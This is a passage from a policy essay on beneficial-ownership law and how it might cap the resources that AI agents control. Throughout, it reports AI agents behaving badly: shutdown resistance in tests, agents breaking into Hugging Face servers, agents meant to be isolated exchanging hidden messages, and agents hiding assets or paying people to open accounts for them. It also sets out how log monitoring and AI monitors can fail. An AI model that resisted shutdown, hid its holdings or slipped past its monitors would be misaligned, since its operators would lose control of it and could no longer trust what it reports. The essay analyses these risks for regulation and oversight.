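Thailand's recent crackdown comes closest to such an event for an ownership test. From January 1, 2026, Thailand required high-risk groups to provide additional financial evidence, according to The Nation. Registrations that officials considered at risk of involving nominees fell by 51 percent in the first quarter from a year earlier, though an earlier report put the fall at 60 percent. They fell by a further 65 percent in April and May after another round of checks. Thailand tightened the rules again on August 1, according to TCIJ's *Thailand Tightens Business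 Registration Rules to Crack Down on Foreign Nominee Companies* (2026).

A fall that large suggests that many of the earlier registrations would have failed a check on the shareholders' money. But it measures deterrence rather than detection, because applicants knew about the new requirement beforehand. Some honest investors may have given up because of the paperwork, and some dishonest ones may have found a structure that officials don't classify as risky.

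Random checks would measure evasion more directly. Advani, Poux and colleagues recommended them in *Catch Me If You Can* (2023) for Britain's register of overseas companies that own property, alongside checks on particular suspects. If inspectors chose 1,000 companies at random and found false owners at 30, the estimated rate would be about 3 percent, or between 2 and 4 percent allowing for chance. This estimate would miss any nominees who fooled the inspectors. An operator could check an AI agent the same way, by choosing payments at random and tracing where the money went.

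Records of searches in the SEC's online filing database may help reveal hidden groups of shareholders. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* uses them to identify institutions that appeared to know an activist investor was about to file a Schedule 13D. If the activist tipped them off, they and the activist may have been a group, so the SEC could use these records to decide which institutions to investigate.

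### What seems to limit evasion

The regimes differ in how much their tests cover, who has to prove control, who inspects and what a violator stands to lose.

| Regime | What the test covers | Who must prove control | Who inspects | Consequence in a known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five percent rule | Power to vote or sell, but not ordinary cash-settled swaps | The SEC, or a company that sues | SEC staff and the company itself | Musk's trust paid $1.5 million over an alleged saving of $150 million |
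| Banks | Votes, board seats, dealings and contracts | The investor must disprove it once a presumption applies | The Federal Reserve, with limited access abroad | BCCI had to give up its shares after almost nine years |
| Television | Votes, programming and debt, but not advertising sales | The FCC, unless a listed link applies | The FCC, which had no count of service agreements in 2014 | The FCC proposed $1.8 million in penalties and ordered a sale |
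| Airlines | The whole relationship | The airline must show that Americans control it | The Department of Transportation, helped by rivals | Virgin America could not fly until it changed its contracts |
| Sanctions | Ownership of 50 percent or more | The Treasury, if ownership is below 50 percent | Banks and trading partners, as well as the Treasury | Sulzer escaped the sanctions with a 48.83 percent shareholder |
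| British company register | More than 25 percent, or other control | The government | Almost nobody checked filings before 2024 | One conviction by 2018 |

Under a broad test, some avoidance counts as a violation, so recorded violations may rise even if people behave better. The five percent rule has the opposite effect for investors who buy quickly. According to *The Law and Economics of Blockholder Disclosure*, Congress chose not to forbid buying past 5 percent before the report is due, so an investor who reaches 9 percent within the deadline has not evaded the rule.

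The Treasury seems to be broadening its sanctions test. In 2026 it published warning signs of sham transactions. Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance on "sham transactions" erodes the Fifty Percent Rule for ownership* (2026) says they weaken the clear line between ownership and control. The broader test should catch more sales to relatives and front men, but banks will find it harder to know which companies they may deal with.

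The burden of proof matters most when it also decides who keeps the asset during the dispute. Virgin America rearranged its ownership within about a year and a half because it could not fly until it had satisfied the government. Nexstar already ran WPIX, so the FCC had to build a case while Nexstar collected the revenue. Requiring prior approval did not stop BCCI, however, because its investors lied and the Federal Reserve could not see the loan files.

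Better inspection might therefore prevent more evasion than a broader definition would. The SEC said in 2023 that some investors had improperly used Schedule 13G to hide their wish for control. Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why the SEC did not simply enforce the existing rules against them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Declines to Support Final Rules on Beneficial Ownership* (2023). Her point is sensible, though the SEC would still need evidence of what those investors intended.

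Owners can also move their holdings to places where nobody inspects them. *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026) describes research by Jinhwan Kim of Stanford and colleagues, who found 632 subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, compared with 22 in its annual report. Part of the gap may be lawful, since annual reports often leave out minor subsidiaries. The share of oligarch-affiliated companies based in tax havens rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 30 percent in 2023. Sanctioned firms in European Union countries with ownership disclosure rules increased their number of tax-haven subsidiaries by 55 to 200 percent compared with sanctioned firms not subject to such rules. The rules may therefore have led some owners to hide their holdings elsewhere, and Kim recommends that countries adopt the same rules.

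Penalties must be large enough to offset the chance of not being caught. If the authorities catch one evader in three and let those they catch keep their gains, the penalty must be more than three times the gain for evasion to lose money on average. The penalty for Musk's trust would have been too small even if the SEC caught every late filer.

The Treasury has been much harsher with people who help sanctioned owners. In June 2025 it announced a penalty of about $216 million against GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, for knowingly managing investments for the sanctioned Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov, according to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*. The case arose from a single $20 million investment, according to King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era of Control-Based Sanctions*. GVA presumably earned a fee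 worth much less than $20 million. A penalty nearly eleven times the investment gives other managers a strong reason to refuse such clients, even when American courts can't reach the hidden owner.

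## Companies run by AI agents: who would be recorded as the owner

Nominees, sham sales and shell companies hide a person, whom an investigator can find with enough time and access. If an AI agent forms a company and runs it alone, there may be no person to find, and a register that accepts only human owners would have nobody to list.

### Four situations

In May 2025 the Tax Justice Network described four ways AI might take part in forming and running companies. In one, a person uses AI to invent an identity, with false documents, and registers a company under it. In another, a person uses AI to register companies in bulk, as some firms already do when they create companies to sell later. In both cases a human still decides what the companies do. An invented nominee is harder to deal with than a real one only because nobody can question him.

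In the third situation, a person sets up a company but leaves all its decisions to an AI. In the fourth, the AI sets up the company and makes all its decisions. For example, someone might ask a freely available AI model to make money, and the model might decide to form a company.

| Situation | Ownership test | Control test | Benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human uses AI to invent an identity | The human, once someone exposes the fake | The human | The human |
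| A human uses AI to register many companies | The human | The human | The human |
| A human registers a company that an AI runs | The human | Possibly nobody | The human, if the profits go to him |
| An AI registers and runs a company | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody | Any human who receives the profits |

The third situation, as the Tax Justice Network describes it, requires an AI that makes its own decisions, in ways that even its developers can't always predict or control. The network argues that a founder who merely pays for such a service has no real influence over the company. By contrast, a founder who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls it, because the program carries out his decisions.

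That goes a little too far. A founder who owns all the shares can usually dismiss the AI, and under several American tests a power counts even if nobody uses it. For example, the SEC's staff still treat a shareholder as a beneficial owner if she can take back her adviser's authority within 60 days. Under such a test, the founder would have control unless he had given up the power to intervene. In the fourth situation, the test could easily identify nobody as having control, since the person who typed the request may own no shares in the company and may not know that it exists.

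### Recording whoever benefits

The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, proposes registering any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already takes the right to receive dividends into account when it defines beneficial owners. Registrars would need to know about a company's bank accounts, assets and payments as well as its owner's passport. The group also wants the law to be able to hold the registered person liable for harm the company causes.

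Suppose an agent forms a company with no human shareholders. The company makes $5,000 a month after costs, and the agent spends all of it on inventory and computing power. After three years the agent has put $180,000 into the business, and no human has received a dividend or has a right to one, so a test based on dividends would not identify anyone as the owner.

A broader test could cover anyone who gains in any way, but that would include the company's suppliers, customers and cloud provider. If the test left out people who merely received a fair price for what they sold, it might again cover nobody. The remedy assumes, as the Tax Justice Network openly states, that people will go on using AI for their own profit. This is probably true of most AI-run companies. But an agent that reinvests everything grows its holdings fastest, so it's the one a cap would most need to cover.

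Even when the benefit test does find someone, it identifies a person to tax or sue. It doesn't measure what the agent can direct.

### At least one verified human

Knobel, of the Tax Justice Network, proposed a stricter rule that August in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He imagines an agent asked to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the shoe's appeal by selling it, which requires a company and a bank account. Anyone registering a company in Britain must give the name and address of each initial shareholder, but an agent could invent these and generate a picture of a passport. European Union countries must let people form at least some private companies online, and in Estonia this can take less than two hours. Knobel thinks companies without humans may already exist, since few countries let outsiders check.

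Knobel would require every company to have at least one human who accepts liability if nobody else is responsible. That person would prove their identity face to face, perhaps at a bank or police station, and countries could require them to be a resident. The check would be repeated whenever the company changed hands, because an agent could otherwise buy a ready-made company. Knobel would also suspend remote company formation until officials can reliably detect faked videos.

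The rule would give victims someone to sue and expose circular ownership. But people already lend their names to companies for money, and the Thai accountants who held shares in about twelve companies each had presumably passed an identity check. Liability would make lending a name riskier only for people with money to lose. Like the senior manager whom a bank records when it can't find an owner, the verified human might have no say in what the company does.

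### A company with no members

American law may already allow a company without any human owner. A corporation is unlikely to work because states require human directors, and a partnership normally needs at least two partners. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, is flexible enough to operate without them. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes how a person could form an LLC and sign an operating agreement (the contract that governs the company) obliging it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

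Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. An operating agreement could apparently remove this rule, because it isn't among the grounds for dissolution that the Act says an agreement can't change, such as fraud and illegality. New York's statute gives a memberless company 180 days, or "such other period as is provided in the operating agreement".

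Fagan regards the LLC as the surest route to a company without human managers, but he doubts that it works. He thinks existing law probably prohibits such companies, and he is unsure whether one could lawfully last beyond the 90 days. Bayern's argument depends partly on the drafters having left the 90-day rule off a list. They may have meant to let members waive the rule, or they may never have imagined anyone wanting a company permanently without members. John Nay, who founded the AI company Norm Ai, took a view closer to Bayern's in a 2023 essay in *Science*. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, written with Delaware's secretary of state (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), he recalls that he had found no clear legal bar in several states to a company that an AI agent runs by itself.

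A dispute might never reach a court, because Delaware doesn't collect the names of an LLC's members and the federal government no longer asks American companies who owns them. An LLC whose last member had left would look like any other in the state's records. An AI agent could also move everything the company owns well within the 90 days before the company had to dissolve.

### Why AI agents are hard to count

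Recording a human owner doesn't settle which AI is running the company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined household in 2030. The owner lets Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, speed up his internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on OpenAI's GPT and send out a group of cheap Qwen models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. The Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

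That story could contain one Claude agent or eighteen, and the GPT and Qwen models could be separate agents or parts of the same one. Copies may act as a unit if their goals are identical, or compete if their instructions differ. A developer can gradually replace all of an agent's model, instructions and memory. Some agents last only seconds. Nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, so observers must infer them from its behavior, but two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

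Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity links each action to a human who may be responsible for it, as banks do when they check who their customers are. "Thick" identity divides AIs into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. They think the law needs both, because even a careful human can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does, just as an employer can't prevent every crime by an employee.

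They explain thick identity with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, the authorities blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, the authorities have to punish both. The right unit to punish therefore depends on the twins' goals, not on the number of bodies.

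There is a little experimental evidence that the same question matters for AI. Palisade Research tested whether AI models would interfere with an attempt to shut them down. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and his co-authors infer that some models may care about the survival of their copies. The result fits that reading, but the models may instead have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

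### Owned by humans and run by AIs

The paper's solution starts from its "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an agent needs resources, above all computing power, whatever its goal. With more computing power, an agent can run more copies and reason for longer, and without any it stops. A court that can take away an agent's resources therefore has some power over what the agent does.

Knobel disagrees, at least about deterrence. He argues that punishment works on people because they fear being caught, and that no penalty would trouble an AI. Arbel and colleagues answer that fear isn't necessary, because a system that pursues a goal will tend to choose a different course if the first one becomes more heavily penalized. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation shows that models can take a penalty into account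 when someone describes it to them. But an agent has much less reason to do so if it expects to finish its task before a court can act, or if it keeps its money where no court can reach it.

One proposal is for an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to hold these resources. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. AIs would run it, but identified humans would have to own it, and a change of owner would take effect only once entered in the public record, as with land.

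Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and the law would recognize only actions that carry its signature. The AI with the main key could issue limited permissions to other AIs. One copy of Claude might be able to inspect the network settings, for example, while another could spend up to $100. A public registry would hold the matching codes, so a bank could verify an agent's signature and permissions in well under a second. If the registry listed a $10,000 limit on an agent's commitments for the company, a larger transaction would fail. The signatures would also leave a trail for investigators.

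The company couldn't escape responsibility by blaming one of its AIs, because any action with a valid signature would count as the company's own. Its human owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could hold those owners liable for more if they had left the company with too little money or used it for fraud.

The A-corp proposal doesn't rely on officials to work out which AIs share a goal. It predicts that A-corps will do this themselves, because an AI that gives broad powers to another with different goals may lose the company's money. In its example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second research cars to the airport but not spend anything. If it gave the second too much power, both might rush to spend the money on their own trips until the company ran out.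 Over time, the A-corps that survived would be those with consistent goals.

This is plausible for a company that has to survive on its own earnings for years. But a badly organized A-corp could do a lot of damage before it failed, and its victims could usually claim only whatever assets it had left. An A-corp with perfectly consistent goals could also prosper by harming people, if nobody caught it.

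The A-corp would make holdings visible without limiting them. A limit of $10,000 per transaction, like the limit on an agent's card, doesn't restrict the total. Arbel and his co-authors mention limits on size only when they discuss the fear that AIs will come to control much of the economy. They say voters could later decide to tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. They expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage AIs from forming a separate A-corp for every copy. These costs may not be enough, given that the British register lists one person as the owner of 1,296 companies. An official could use the public record to add up all the A-corps that belong to one human, but not necessarily all those that one AI runs.

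The proposal would eventually make registration compulsory, at least in areas such as finance and healthcare. Customers who want to be able to sue will insist on dealing with an A-corp, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no such choice. Other businesses may prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. The law would therefore have to penalize both the unregistered agent and any business that dealt with it without checking its registration.

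Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, draws the opposite conclusion and would ban companies run by algorithms. He thinks they would be useful mainly for crime and would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and his co-authors reply that a large country could still refuse these companies access to its markets and computing power. That reply is fairly strong for businesses that need American customers but weaker for an agent that can rent computers elsewhere and sell online.

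### Argentina, Delaware and a two-tier design

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the people who proposed the A-corp, discusses the bill. Such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. But the bill has no registry of agents, no digital keys and no disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to tell which company's agent was responsible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the world's economic and political systems. The post accepts that this could happen under a bill like Argentina's, but argues that registration and credentials that the state can withdraw would prevent it.

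Delaware is considering a more cautious version, the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC). According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, and the company would have a single member, a person or another company. The member would have to supply adequate capital, and the AIC would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the member had failed to fund it properly or had used it for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law.

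AICs could operate only in a trial that ends after 30 months. A committee including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the state's chief justice would decide which ones to admit. AICs could not engage in banking, and officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Each would have to tell the people it deals with that it is a test company, when the test will end and how to complain. The article mentions no public record of who the member is. If the member is itself a company, finding a human would take at least one more step.

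Both authors have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state who would sit on the committee, and Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework. They warn that unless AI-run companies have somewhere to operate legally, the activity will move offshore. The growing number of Russian subsidiaries in tax havens suggests this does happen.

According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, a Delaware committee had proposed the legislation by July 2026 but nobody had introduced it, and the state's General Assembly would probably receive it in 2027. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. He also reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for a business law blog, doubts that an AIC would protect its owners. If she is right, his concern is less serious. The protection depends largely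 on how much capital the committee considers adequate. If an AIC with $50,000 caused a loss of $2 million, the victims would get at most $50,000 unless they could show that the member should have put in more.

A two-tier design would keep humans closer to the decisions. A holding company under human control would own a single-purpose operating company run by an AI. The humans could then replace the AI or close the business. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

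An official could use ordinary control tests to identify the humans at the top and add up all the operating companies below them. An operating company's stated purpose restricts what it may do but not how large it may become, so a company set up to sell shoes could own a thousand shoe shops. The humans might also approve everything the AI suggested, like the Jersey trustees who never refused a request from Sheikh Fahad.

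| Proposal | Who is on record | Effect on holdings | An agent that stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit test | Any human who gains | Makes payments visible, with no limit | Appears under nobody's name if no human gains |
| One verified human | At least one liable human | Adds a name, with no limit | Cannot lawfully form or buy a company |
| A-corp | Its human owners, publicly | Makes assets visible and can limit single transactions | Has no legal way to own property, and businesses would have to refuse it if registration were compulsory |
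| Delaware's AIC | One member, who may be a company | Requires a log and a minimum of capital, with no maximum | Remains under existing law, without the AIC's protection from debts |
| Two-tier design | The humans who control the holding company | Limits the purpose but not the amount | Faces no new restriction |

### Agents that create other agents

An agent can also create new agents that nobody asked for. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that these would belong to no one, which could leave their income untaxed and let them undercut competitors who pay tax. Fagan argues that the doctrine of accession in property law already covers this case. Under that doctrine, a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow.

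Fagan imagines a company, Parent, that builds an agent called Orphan to find inventions that could link existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan sets up a company of its own and sells medical software based on some of its discoveries. Assuming the law allowed such a company, Fagan would make Parent its owner, because Orphan could have done nothing if Parent hadn't created it, and because Parent would invest less in such agents if it could lose what they produced.

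Fagan concedes that AI agents don't fit neatly into the traditional examples. Unlike a newborn calf, which depends on its mother, a new agent may operate far from its creator and do something quite different. But the rule would suit a cap, because it would attribute everything down the chain to Parent, regardless of what Parent intended. It would also mean that an operator could exceed a cap because of a company it had never heard of.

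When nobody can trace an agent to its creator, Fagan would assign ownership based on where the agent runs. If it is on servers that only one firm uses, it probably came from that firm and should belong to it. If it is on a rented cloud service, it should belong to the first person who gets access to its code and takes control, as a hunter owns the wild animal he catches. The cloud provider has no special claim, because it did nothing to attract the agent. If capturing an agent costs more than the agent is worth, the government or a charity could offer a reward.

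If the law treated whoever found an agent as its owner, the tax office would have someone to tax and officials would have someone to put on a register. But the agent would have no owner until somebody caught it. The rule could also reward the person who hid his connection to the agent, if he came forward as its finder without taking on its earlier debts. To prevent this, courts would need to ask finders about their past links to the agent, which nobody could trace before.

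### Agents with no traceable owner

Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI had both made and used them, so it was an obvious defendant. In other cases, the creator might die, release the agent on purpose or live in North Korea. The agent might also sit at the end of a long chain of agents, or run on a model that several people had modified.

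Pearson points out that the A-corp doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes a human owner. The essay explores, without recommending, a system in which untethered agents would have to register and put up capital that a court could seize. Cloud companies would refuse to supply computing power to an agent without credentials. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan compares such an agent to a ship that flies no country's flag, which the authorities may treat as unlawful for that reason alone.

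Agents could still use stolen credentials, privately owned computers or providers that ignore the rule. Pearson accepts that registration would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding, but thinks it would make operating outside the system more expensive for the others. The capital requirement is also circular, because an agent needs money to register but can only have earned that money while unregistered.

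Counting an agent's capital would be difficult too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks met their capital requirements while keeping large risks off their balance sheets. An agent could similarly register one well-funded account and hold other assets elsewhere, perhaps in a digital currency created by agents. It would eventually have to exchange that currency for computing power or electricity, which would give investigators a chance to notice it.

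An agent could also pay a person to open an account or buy hardware for it. The account's recorded owner would then be a human with a genuine passport, and the bank would have no obvious reason to look further.

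## A control test applied to one AI agent

Even when the agent and its operator are known, someone still has to decide which resources to add up. In an invented example, the total varies fivefold depending on which law the method comes from.

Tern, a company that buys and resells used office equipment, runs an AI agent and wants to cap the resources it commands at $100,000. The agent has:

- $70,000 in an account that Tern has set aside for it;
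- authority to spend $40,000 of a customer's money, which the customer can withdraw at any time;
- 30 percent of a small repair company, which has $200,000 in the bank and lets the agent direct all its spending;
- an option to buy $50,000 of computing time at the market price, which it can use in 30 days;
- a swap that gives it the gains and losses on $60,000 of shares belonging to a bank.

An AI agent can't legally own any of this, so the example treats whatever Tern holds for the agent as the agent's own.

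### Five ways to count

The totals below are adapted from ownership laws, none of which uses this exact sum. The SEC counts shares, the FCC counts stations and households, and the Treasury's sanctions rule only gives a yes or no for each company.

| Resource | Title | 50 percent rule | Economic share | Power to direct or acquire | Control in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern's account | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
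| Customer's money | 0 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 | 0 |
| Repair company's money | 0 | 0 | $60,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Option on computing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 | 0 |
| Swap | 0 | 0 | $60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $70,000 | $70,000 | $190,000 | $360,000 | $270,000 |

The title count includes only the account. The customer owns his money, the repair company owns its bank balance, the cloud provider still has the computing time, and the bank owns the shares behind the swap. The agent's 30 percent stake is also property, and adding it at $60,000 would bring the title count to $130,000. The table leaves the stake out because every column measures the company's money rather than the shares.

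The Treasury's 50 percent rule leaves out the repair company's money because the agent owns only 30 percent of the company. If the repair company paid the agent for its work with another 20 percent of the shares, the total would rise from $70,000 to $270,000, even though the agent could spend no more than before.

The economic share measures whose gain or loss it is:

70,000 + (0.30 × 200,000) + 60,000 = $190,000.

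This method includes the swap because the agent gains and loses as if it owned the shares. It excludes the customer's money because the customer bears any loss on it. The option adds nothing as long as the agent would have to pay the market price. The method fits a spending cap badly, because it includes $60,000 of shares that the agent can't sell and leaves out $140,000 that the agent can spend through the repair company.

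The fourth column follows the SEC's rule on beneficial owners. It includes the repair company's money, the customer's money, although he can withdraw his permission, and the computing, which the agent can acquire within 60 days. It leaves out the swap because the swap gives the agent no say over the bank's shares. However, including the option to acquire computing may count the same money twice. If the agent pays for the computing from Tern's account, it will have $20,000 in cash and $50,000 of computing, which is still $70,000. The SEC's rule can ignore the purchase price because it counts shares, not money. Without the option, the total is $310,000.

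To determine control in fact, an official must judge the whole relationship, as the Department of Transportation did with Virgin America. The repair company's money counts in full because the agent decides how to spend it and the other owners have never overruled the agent. The option doesn't count because the agent doesn't have the computing yet. The customer's account doesn't count either, assuming he checks the agent's purchases and has sometimes stopped one. If he never checked, an official could reasonably add his $40,000, which would also bring this total to $310,000.

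The first two methods put the agent $30,000 under the cap, and the other three put it well over. If Tern is worried about what the agent could spend this afternoon, $310,000 is the best figure. The agent could use the customer's money before he noticed, but it has to wait a month for the computing.

### A sliding scale for the repair company

The Federal Reserve's 2020 scale allows an investor fewer other ties to a bank as its share of the votes rises. The repair company would still count toward the agent's total under this scale, because the agent has 30 percent of the votes and 25 percent is enough for control by law. Selling shares wouldn't change that while the agent ran the company's spending, because an investor with a contract to manage a bank is presumed to control it even with less than 5 percent of the votes.

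A similar scale for agents could compare the stake with the share of the company's spending that the agent directs. The percentages here are illustrative.

| Agent's stake in the company | Spending it can direct before all the company's money counts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Under 50% |
| 5% to under 10% | Under 25% |
| 10% to under 25% | Under 10% |
| 25% or more | None |

Below these limits, only the agent's percentage stake would count. At 30 percent, Tern's agent would have the full $200,000 added to the $70,000 in its account. Suppose Tern sells most of the stake, keeps the proceeds away from the agent and leaves it with 8 percent. The repair company also hires a manager, who takes over four-fifths of the spending. Only 8 percent of the $200,000, or $16,000, would then be added, for a total of $86,000.

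But if the agent's part of the spending rises from 20 to 25 percent, the total goes back to $270,000. Tern could avoid this jump by counting the larger of the percentage the agent owns and the percentage it directs. At 25 percent of the spending, the company would then add $50,000. Under this rule, though, four agents that each directed a quarter of the spending would together control all of it, but each would count only $50,000.

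As with banks, Tern could try to disprove a presumption of control, for example by showing that the manager really decides. A record of the manager refusing proposals would be some evidence, as the WPIX case suggests. If the manager had never refused one, Tern could add a few obviously bad purchases to the agent's proposals to see whether the manager stops them.

### Sub-agents, copies and allies

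Tern's agent can also start sub-agents to work for it. Arbel and colleagues cite a claim by the developer of Kimi K2.5 that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If sub-agents' money didn't count toward the agent's total, Tern's agent could hand $10,000 to each of three sub-agents, report a balance of $40,000 and ask Tern to refill the account. The simplest answer is to count anything a sub-agent holds that the agent can take back.

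That might include money the sub-agent uses for its own purposes. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an agent might pay a helper with different goals by letting it spend a little money as it likes. If the agent can cancel that permission, the money remains within its power.

Agents that don't take orders from each other are harder to classify. The five percent rule depends on whether there is an agreement, but copies of one AI model may act alike without one because they reason the same way from the same facts. Arbel and colleagues point out that copies may also compete, if each is trying to be the one that reaches the goal.

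Consider five agents with $60,000 each and a cap of $100,000 on any group. Agent A buys used servers for Tern.

- Agent B runs Tern's payroll on the same model and has no contact with A.
- Agent C works for another company on a different model, and has agreed with A to split a bulk purchase of servers.
- Agent D works for a third company on A's model. It has never been in contact with A but bids for the same servers at the same moment.
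- Agent E books hotel rooms for a fourth company, also on A's model.

| Rule for a group | Counted with A | Total | False positives | Agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | C | $120,000 | None here | D |
| Common operator | B | $120,000 | B | C and D |
| Common model | B, D and E | $240,000 | B and E | C |

Whether it is a mistake to leave out D depends on the purpose of the cap. If Tern only wants to limit what its own agent commands, D is a competitor and shouldn't count. If a regulator is worried about many agents buying the same thing at once, D matters as much as C. Porsche's options on Volkswagen shares had a similar effect on other buyers.

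An agreement test can also produce false positives. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits groups of language-model agents for collusion, distinguishes what the agents' instructions encourage from what the agents do. In cases it calls "collusion-on-paper", the instructions favor collusion but there is almost no sign of it. A test based on the wording of the instructions would wrongly treat those agents as a group. *Colosseum* also has a category for unprompted collusion, which a search of the instructions would miss.

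The evidence may also be hard to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), says that agents might hide messages inside ordinary text or drift into communicating in ways people can't follow. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages and that many had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Such messages can show afterward that agents acted together, but a common-operator rule would have grouped those agents from the start.

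The common-operator rule is also the easiest to apply, because the operator knows which agents it runs. Its false positives become serious in large organizations. A company with 5,000 agents and a group cap of $100,000 could give each an average of $20, and Tern's payroll might stop because A had bought too many servers. Tern could avoid this if it were allowed to show that A and B have separate budgets, instructions and memories. An operator might also try to escape the rule by putting its agents into separate companies, and officials would then again have to work out who controls those companies.

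Grouping agents by the model they run on is much too broad for a cap on one agent. If a million agents ran on the same model, a group cap of $100,000 would allow them ten cents each. Grouping by model could also miss coordination between agents on different models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether language models can settle on the same choice without communicating, as two people who had to meet in a city but couldn't call each other might both go to its main station. Agents on different models might do this by picking whatever option stands out.

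### Enforcing the cap

Officials who enforce ownership laws can require sworn filings, demand documents, impose fines and order a holder to sell. They also hear from rivals, such as the airlines that opposed Virgin America. Tern has fewer powers than a government but can use some of them faster. It can freeze the agent's account, cancel its passwords and read its logs.

Those powers mostly apply only within Tern's own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organization governs alone, agents that several organizations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Tern can cut off its own account immediately. If the repair company has given the agent a separate login to the company's bank, Tern needs the company's help to cancel it. And if the agent has paid a stranger to buy hardware, Tern can ask for it back, but may have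 to go to court if he refuses.

A forced sale also works differently under a cap on resources. When Viktor Vekselberg's company sold Sulzer shares, its stake fell and the sanctions rule no longer applied. If Tern's agent sells its 30 percent of the repair company for $60,000, its economic share stays at $190,000 because it now holds the cash. To lower the total, Tern would have to take the proceeds out of the agent's reach. Tern could then end the swap, with the bank's consent, to bring the total down to $70,000.

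Logs are probably Tern's best advantage over a regulator. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can make an agent record its actions automatically, and more fully than any human employee does. Developers can also read the intermediate reasoning an agent writes out, though it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Payment logs have limits too, since they can show that the agent sent a freelancer $3,000 without showing that he used the money to open an account for the agent.

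Somebody also has to read the logs. People can't keep up with a large number of fast agents, and paying them to try would defeat much of the purpose of using agents. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors. These could work at the same speed, but they might share the faults of the agents they watch, and people who trusted them might become less careful. A monitor that was a copy of the agent might misjudge a bad purchase in the same way.

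The usual penalties don't work well on the agent itself. Ending an agent's authority can be expensive if a business depends on the agent, and some agents may resist. Like Knobel, Kolt doubts that a fine would deter an agent. He also doubts that a damaged reputation would. A developer could train the agent to value its own money, but the agent's interests might then conflict with its operator's. This would be a particular problem for a cap on what the agent holds, because the agent would have a reason to hide what it had.

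So the penalties have to fall mainly on people and companies. But a control test can backfire. Kolt quotes a warning that if operators are liable only for agents they control, they can escape liability by not controlling them. Tern might stop checking the repair company's payments for that reason. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. Tern would be a natural defendant even if it had never checked a payment, because it could have limited the agent's authority at the start.

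California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suit followed several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. If California wins, the case could give operators a strong reason to watch their agents, though it concerns security failures, not how much an agent controls.

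Rivals may be less useful here than in corporate disputes, because a competing bidder can see that someone keeps buying all the servers but may not know that the buyer is an AI agent, let alone which one.

### Registering agents

A register could identify the competing bidder. The proposals differ mainly in what they would record and whether the record limits what an agent can do.

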